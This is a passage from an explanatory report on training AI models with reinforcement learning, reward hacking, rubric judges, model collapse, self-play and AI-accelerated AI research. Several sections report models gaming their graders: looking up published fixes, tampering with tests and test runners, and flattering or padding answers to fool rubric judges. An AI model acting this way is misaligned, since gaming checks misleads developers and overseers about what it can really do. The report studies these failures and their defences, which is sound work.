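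Realism did not explain which environments did the least damage to other skills. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved those skills better than training on the household simulation did. Four environments are too few to establish why, but the result gives some reason to doubt Surge AI's emphasis on realism. Commercial developers train on many environments at once, often with large models, and their models probably lose less of their other skills. The experiment still makes it hard to argue that practice at any multi-step task builds a general ability to act.

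The training method also affects what a model loses. Zou and colleagues compared SFT on recorded agentic attempts with on-policy distillation, in which the fine-tuned model taught a fresh copy of the starting model. They tested both models on ClawEval, counting a task as solved only if all three attempts succeeded. The student scored 4.5 points above the starting model and 1.1 points below its teacher.

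On GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science, the student stayed close to the starting model and scored 4.5 points above its teacher. SFT had therefore damaged an ability that the agentic tasks did not train. On-policy distillation avoided most of this damage, probably because the student learned from text it already tended to write, so its parameters had to change less. However, GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the 4.5-point gap is nine questions, and Zou and colleagues report no other test of general ability for this comparison. The teacher had not been trained with RL, so this comparison can't show whether RL does similar damage.

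### Reward hacking as another explanation

A model's score can also rise because it has learned to get the reward without doing the task. GRPO reinforces tricks like this as readily as real solutions. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts to fix a bug, of which two fix it, four trick the grader and ten fail. The grader rewards six attempts, and each of those six gets an advantage of +1.29. Because twice as many attempts trick the grader as fix the bug, training reinforces tricks twice as much in total, and they become more common in the next round.

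In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a short GRPO run raised the share of answers the grader accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same thing happened in all five repeats. A developer who saw only the reward would have thought the training had worked. But the starting model already exploited the grader in 56.2% of its answers, and ordinary training runs probably start with far less cheating.

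Microsoft AI found three main kinds of reward hacking in its coding environments. A language model reviewed attempts, and people checked the ones it flagged.

The environments come from public projects, so an agent with internet access could look up the published fix. Microsoft AI turned off internet access or limited it to what the task needed. Agents also searched a project's own version history for the fix, so the company deletes the later history but keeps the earlier history, because programmers legitimately use it.

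Agents also tampered with the tests. Besides hiding the new tests, Microsoft AI restores any test files the agent has changed. An agent can still interfere with the software that runs the tests. The company says this is hard to prevent completely, and it continues to monitor attempts and add defences. It doesn't report how common any of the three were or how much they raised scores.

The most direct way to detect a gain that comes from exploiting a faulty grader is to repair the grader and grade the same attempts again. Suppose a model's score rises from 40% to 60% during training, but only from 38% to 45% under the repaired grader. Then 13 of the 20 points came from the faulty grader. Repeating the training with the repaired grader would show how much the model could have learned without the loophole.

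Testing the model on another benchmark is less conclusive, because the benchmark may have the same flaw as the training environment. Microsoft AI notes that SWE-bench once let agents access later project history, though its maintainers have since fixed this. A model that had learned to look up that history during training could have done the same on the benchmark, and its higher score would have looked like a skill carrying over.

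*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates reward hacking from cases where an agent made an ordinary mistake and the grader was too weak to catch it. In both cases the agent passes when it should have failed, so the score overstates what it can do.

### Work that needs judgement

Practice on tasks with automatic checks may not help much with work that needs judgement. In Epoch AI's comparison, for example, reasoning models did little better than others at writing fiction. Developers therefore also train models directly on such work, using a list of written criteria called a rubric. A model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

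Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for the dose and 2 for saying when to seek urgent help. An answer that names the right drug and says when to seek urgent help but leaves out the dose scores 7/10, or 0.7. A longer answer that adds the dose and a false claim about side effects scores 1.0, because no criterion covers the false claim.

Good criteria are hard to write. *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), from Paper Instruments, a company that trains models for office work, gives an example about advice to a company board. A criterion that requires the exact phrase "sole forecast basis" rejects good answers with different wording, while one that requires only a "useful forecast update" accepts answers that omit an important legal condition. A better criterion states what the board can approve now and what its lawyers still have to clear.

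The company trained GLM-5.3 Flash with RL on model-written tasks of this kind in finance, law, consulting and operations. The model's average score on six office-work benchmarks rose by 4.1 points while it wrote 6.5% fewer tokens, so longer answers probably don't explain the gain. The company also reports that the model beat Claude Fable 5 on an internal test, but that comparison deserves less weight because the company designed both the training and the test.

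The Corecraft results are also evidence for using rewards based on written criteria. A model judge set the reward during training, but Tool Decathlon uses execution-based checks, so GLM 4.6's gain there can't have come only from learning what the judge scores highly. However, many of Corecraft's criteria are factual, such as whether the model points out that a power supply is too weak for a graphics card. The results are therefore weaker evidence that such rewards would help with work that depends on taste.

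The judge's quality makes a large difference. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then checked the criteria that the trained model had newly begun to get credit for. The table shows the share that all three rejected.

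| Judge used in training | Medicine (%) | Science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39 to 65 | rose from 63 to 75 |
| Strong | 15 to 21, no upward trend | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 with the weak judge and then lost a quarter of its gain, while with the strong judge it was still rising at the end of training. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit to answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, only implied what was required, or were on the right topic but did not make the required point.

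Even a good judge can't make up for a poor rubric. *Checking the Checkers* found that judges preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the starting model when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% of prompts when they compared the answers without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, like the longer medical answer in the example above. HealthBench also marks answers against written criteria, so the improvement there may partly reflect the same bias towards completeness. All these judges were models, although Mahmoud and colleagues found that the three checkers agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

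Models also learn to influence the judge in ways unrelated to the rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the known tricks. In an experiment in *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which led the judge to accept wrong results. Adding a general check on style stopped this.

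*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes checking for such tricks by having a stronger judge from another model family score the answers every 20 training steps. A growing gap between the two judges' scores suggests reward hacking. The check fails if the model learns to fool both judges. *Checking the Checkers* describes models that were trained against judges that reason before scoring. These models also fooled the stronger judge meant to catch them, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test.

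Microsoft AI combined several kinds of reward to train its model for helpfulness and safety. It used automatic checks where it could, such as for word limits, and found them less prone to reward hacking. Judges with rubrics tended to favour longer answers, so the company penalised answers outside an acceptable length range. For style, it had judges mark answers from 0 to 2, because a finer scale was easier to exploit.

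Microsoft AI also used a reward model trained on human preferences, which scored answers from 1 to 5. In one check, 87.8% of the answers that broke the company's safety policy scored 3 or more. The company therefore gives answers that break the policy the lowest possible reward, however well written they are.

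## Does training on a model's own output keep paying off?

Reward hacking does extra damage in a training loop, because the next model learns from the flawed output that the grader accepted. A loop can also make models worse without a grader, or stop improving them after a round or two. The outcome depends largely on whether developers train on a model's output as it is, mix it with real data, or check it and discard what fails.

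### How model collapse happens

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studied chains of models, each trained on the previous model's output. In the early stage of collapse, the models lose rare material. In the late stage, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

Rare material can disappear even if every model learns its training data perfectly, because each model sees only a limited sample. For example, if one document in 1,000 mentions a fact, a model that has learned that frequency exactly can still generate a training set in which no document mentions it.

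1. The model writes 1,000 documents. On average one mentions the fact, but there is a 37% chance that none does (0.999^1000).
2. The next model trains only on those documents. If none mentions the fact, the model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. If two happen to mention it, the model learns a frequency of 2 in 1,000.
3. That model writes another 1,000 documents, and the frequency drifts again.

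The chance that the fact has vanished is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. A fact in one document out of ten would almost certainly survive ten rounds. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that if the sample size stays fixed and no new data arrives, all the documents will eventually be the same. In this example that would take on the order of a thousand rounds. Real models also collapse because a network may be unable to represent the data exactly and because training may not find the best parameters.

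Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training on model output with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They cut a collection of Wikipedia articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block, and fine-tuned the next model on the predictions. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. Later models were 20 to 28 points worse when they trained on no real text, but only slightly worse when each round included a random 10% of the original data.

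A careful developer faces less risk than this experiment suggests. Nobody checked the generated text, and the team produced it with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so drops unusual text faster than ordinary sampling does.

### Keeping the real data

Developers seldom discard their real data when they generate synthetic data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two methods, one that replaces the training data with the model's output in each round and one that adds that output to the existing data.

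They analysed linear regression, where the error has an exact formula. Call the error of a model trained once on real data 1 unit. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, every round adds another unit, so the error in round n is n units. If developers keep everything, the newest data makes up only 1/n of the training set in round n. Its noise then shifts the model only 1/n as far, and because the formula squares the error, the round adds 1/n² units. The total is

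1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10 units with replacement and 1.55 with everything kept. In experiments with small language models trained on children's stories, replacement made predictions steadily worse, while keeping everything held them level or improved them slightly.

The result shows that collapse is avoidable but gives no reason to expect a gain. In the regression, the error after many rounds is still 64% higher than if the developers had stopped after training on the real data. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a more hopeful theory, in which successive learners settle on a structured data set instead of degrading, but the theory covers only simplified, linear networks.

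Researchers also disagree about how much synthetic data a training mixture can include before it does harm. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its data set grows. If the synthetic data contains a consistent error, a fixed share of it shifts the result by a fixed amount, which more data in the same proportions will not average out. But the shift may be too small to notice, since in a simple average a 1% share moves the result by only 1% of the synthetic data's error.

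In practice, developers have successfully used far larger shares. Rewritten text made up a third of the mixture in the study Tramel cites, and synthetic text made up 40% of BeyondWeb's mixture and 12.5% to 37.5% in Yang and colleagues' bootstrapped pretraining. In all three cases, models wrote the text from real documents and the researchers trained on it once, so errors had little chance to build up. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) presents the bootstrapping work as a small step towards models that keep improving themselves, but a gain from one round is not evidence that a second round would help.

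### What a check adds

To gain from its own output, a model needs information it does not already have, and a check can supply some. Suppose a share p of the model's answers are right, and the developer keeps only the answers that pass a check. If the check accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, the share of right answers in the resulting data set is

p·a / [p·a + (1 − p)·b].

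The table applies this to a model that is right 30% of the time.

| Check | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right answers in the data set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Good judge | 90 | 10 | 79 |
| Weak judge | 60 | 40 | 39 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 30 |

The model wrote every answer in all four data sets, so the improvement comes entirely from the difference between a and b. A test suite adds information about which programs work, and a proof checker about which arguments are valid. Selecting answers by coin toss adds no information, so training on them would at best leave the model no worse than before.

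A student that learned to match the good judge's data set would start the next round with 79% of its answers right. The same judge would then raise that share to 97%, provided its mistakes were random.

### When a model judges no better than it produces

A judge's mistakes are seldom random. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one except the tenth that contain an error it never detects. If 30 out of 100 answers are right, it accepts those 30 and 7 wrong ones, so the first round raises the share of right answers from 30% to 81%. Every remaining wrong answer contains the undetected error, so the judge then accepts everything. The second round therefore changes nothing, even though this judge is slightly more accurate on the original answers than the good judge in the table.

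A model that judges its own work is especially likely to run into this, because it may not notice its own errors. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's accuracy rises when it filters its own answers. This gain, the *generation–verification gap*, can be large when checking an answer is easier than finding one, as with sudoku. A version of the gap grew with pretraining compute. But when they repeated the filtering and training without outside information, the gains usually ran out within two or three rounds.

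*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes similar limits on models that revise their own text. Revision routinely stops helping within a few iterations, and models often fail to correct an error even when they have its exact location.

The gap can be very small in work that has no exact answer. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026) compared models with experienced humans at choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the humans on 60% of 92 pairs. Another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about 10 points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. If Anthropic let it pick which proposals a successor should imitate, the selection would add little.

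One way to keep the gap open is to use a different judge. Tan and colleagues propose a cycle in which each finished model rewrites and judges the pretraining data of the next. They argue that a finished model can apply what it learned from its whole training set to each document, which gives its successor a better training signal than it had. This is plausible, but the judges in their experiments were much larger than the student, so the experiments don't show whether a model can keep improving successors of its own size.

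### Gains that shrink from round to round

Suppose the first round of a loop adds 10 points to a score, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. After four rounds the total is 18.75 points, and it never exceeds 20, however long the loop runs. More generally, if each gain is r times the last and r is below 1, the total never exceeds

first gain ÷ (1 − r).

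If each round's gain is a constant r times the previous one, then with r = 0.9 the total gain approaches ten times the first. The total grows without limit only if r is 1 or more, meaning the gains don't shrink. A test score couldn't show unlimited growth because it can't rise above 100%, so researchers would need an open-ended measure such as the length of the tasks a model can complete.

The gains will shrink unless the improved model keeps finding problems it solves only some of the time. The check must stay reliable on these harder problems, and the model's attempts must stay varied enough to include new solutions. Each round must also require no more compute than the last for the same gain. Microsoft AI's log-linear curves suggest that this last condition isn't met in ordinary RL.

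Gains can fade quickly, as the published scores for each round of two training loops show. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), known as SPIN, Chen, Deng and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to prefer example answers generated by ChatGPT over its own. After each round, the improved model wrote new answers to compare with the examples.

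In *R-Zero* (2025), Huang, Yu and colleagues started with two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base. The first wrote mathematics problems and received the highest reward when the second was uncertain of the answer. The second then trained on these problems, treating its own most common answer as correct. In the table, the SPIN scores are averages over general tests, and the R-Zero scores are averages over mathematics tests.

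| Loop | Starting score (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 58.1 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| R-Zero | 42.6 | +5.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 | – |

SPIN's gains come close to the halving pattern. This is expected, because the example answers are the only outside information and the model has less to learn from them as its own answers become more similar.

R-Zero got 84% of its total gain in the first round. Its problems became harder with each round, as intended, but the majority vote it used for feedback became less accurate. The vote gave the right answer for 79% of problems in the first round and 63% in the third. Without an exact check, making the problems harder also makes the feedback less reliable.

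### Self-play with an exact check

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by having a model set itself programming puzzles and running the code to find the answers.

1. The model writes a short program and an input for it.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. Programs that crash or give inconsistent results drop out.
3. The model attempts three kinds of puzzle. It predicts the output, works out an input that would give a certain output, or writes a program that fits a set of examples.
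4. The interpreter checks each attempt, and right answers earn a reward.
5. The model also earns a reward for setting the puzzle, equal to 1 minus the share of attempts that solved it. The reward is zero if every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed.

The model receives a reward of 0.875 for writing a puzzle that is solved in one of eight attempts, and 0.5 for one that is solved in half of them. It is therefore rewarded most for puzzles it can only just solve, and these get harder as it improves.

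Zhao and colleagues trained models through self-play, without outside problems or answers. A 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. The gain in mathematics, where the interpreter gave no direct feedback on the test problems, was about three times the gain in programming. Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. For gains to compound, stronger models would have to gain more from self-play, as they did here. But the larger models were stronger because of pretraining, not earlier self-play, so the comparison is only indirect evidence of compounding.

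In formal mathematics, a proof checker takes the place of the interpreter. In *STP* (2025), Dong and Ma trained one model both to state new conjectures and to prove them in Lean. It proved 28.5% of the statements in the LeanWorkbook collection. The previous best result was 13.2%, achieved by repeatedly attempting a fixed list of statements and training on the proofs found. With a fixed list, a model soon runs out of statements that it can prove only occasionally, and new conjectures can replace them. This kind of self-play offers a way around the kind of plateau that Khatri and colleagues saw when training on a fixed set of problems.

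Self-play is harder to set up for software, because a useful bug has to sit inside a working project. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had a model plant bugs in real code repositories and then repair them, using tests to define success. The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a model trained on human-written issues. The method still relied on human data, since people wrote the repositories.

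Exact checks let a model keep making its own problems without corrupting the answers. R-Zero shows that the answers can degrade without such checks. The checks don't guarantee that the problems are useful, because a model can write ever harder puzzles about contrived programs and learn little that helps with other tasks. These three projects also trained in long continuous runs and reported total gains, so their results don't show whether later self-play added as much per unit of computation as earlier self-play.

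### Models that do AI research

A model can also improve its successor by helping researchers build it, through code, experiments and ideas. This doesn't require training on the model's output, so model collapse doesn't directly threaten it, but it still needs a reliable check.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how much its researchers rely on agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks delegated in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase.

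Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and the mix changed over the period. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones throughout the period. If 26% of delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and 72% of the tasks they delegate are easy, the rate rises to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The real agents surely did improve, but we can't tell from these figures by how much. Running time is even weaker evidence because it measures activity, not useful results.

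The interviews give more direct evidence that a model contributed to a later one. Staff credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. The interviews don't show how large that contribution was, and staff still complained about the agents' research judgement.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a sceptical conclusion from the same OpenAI data. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, extrapolations from benchmarks gave a time horizon 33 times as long as the one Naam found for real work inside OpenAI. The horizon for real work also grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies poor performance on open-ended research as an unresolved bottleneck,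 but leaves open whether self-improvement depends on solving it.

### Measuring research judgement

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of research ability, proposing experiments and interpreting their results. A model did both for eight AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent carried out the experiments. Each run had 40 hours on a single GPU. For comparison, the researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task.

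The main measure is the *compute multiplier*. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and the model needs 20 to reach the same score, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before that.

A different measure from the same runs, the quality of the final result regardless of the computation used, shows no acceleration. It has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. The best models now reach an expert's level much sooner, but how far they get within the full 40 hours has improved at the same pace as before. The two measures differ partly because, once a model passes the expert's best score, the multiplier depends only on when it did so, not on any further progress.

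Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' submissions by novelty. Every component in them already existed in the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, most of which combined published methods, so the lack of invention may reflect the tasks as much as the models.

All eight tasks have a fast and accurate score, which real research often lacks. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both drops are large and in the direction the self-play results would suggest, but with so few tasks, neither is statistically significant. The models built their own tests instead, and Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real scores poorly. In the main runs, models were also worse than experts at deciding whether a result was significant. In the best human runs,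 people first measured random variation and later ignored improvements smaller than it, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

TasteVal doesn't measure compounding, because it compares finished models without tracing what went into them. Developers increased their spending on computation, data and staff over the same period, so the multiplier could have doubled every three months even if no model had helped to build another.

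### Is faster research enough to sustain itself?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about the whole loop. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration. This was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that judgment.

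Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled rate implies more than a one-time increase. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from more computation and from better methods. If the total rate doubles because of better methods alone, methods must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.
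2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and computation keeps to its old growth, the work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Each new improvement then takes more work, so the help from AI must keep growing just to hold the doubled rate.

Cotra estimates that AI currently speeds up researchers' work roughly 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff report informally. On this argument, steady progress at twice the old rate is a sign that AI's help is still increasing. The figures depend heavily on the assumption that researchers' work and computation matter equally. If computation matters more, doubling the rate would require even more help from AI, and it would be harder to believe that AI explains the doubling.

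In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says METR has found no strong diminishing returns so far. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Epoch AI, however, found that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. A compounding loop should eventually make the score rise faster, but the index covers models from many companies, so it could miss an acceleration inside one of them.

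Jaffe and Sherburn use an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues to estimate what self-sustaining progress would take. In that model, each point gained on Epoch AI's index makes the next point harder to gain, so AI must raise total research effort by about 17% per point for progress to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual increase at about 9%, counting only the extra research work that better models do with the same inference compute.

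TasteVal suggests a further contribution. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, so each point makes experimental compute about 16% more effective. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that this would make progress self-sustaining over most of the plausible range for the return to better researchers, which is also uncertain.

That result assumes that TasteVal's trend continues, that it applies to research on far larger systems, and that AI directs every experiment. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, progress would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of the range. It would not be self-sustaining at all once experiments accounted for more than about 30% of spending.
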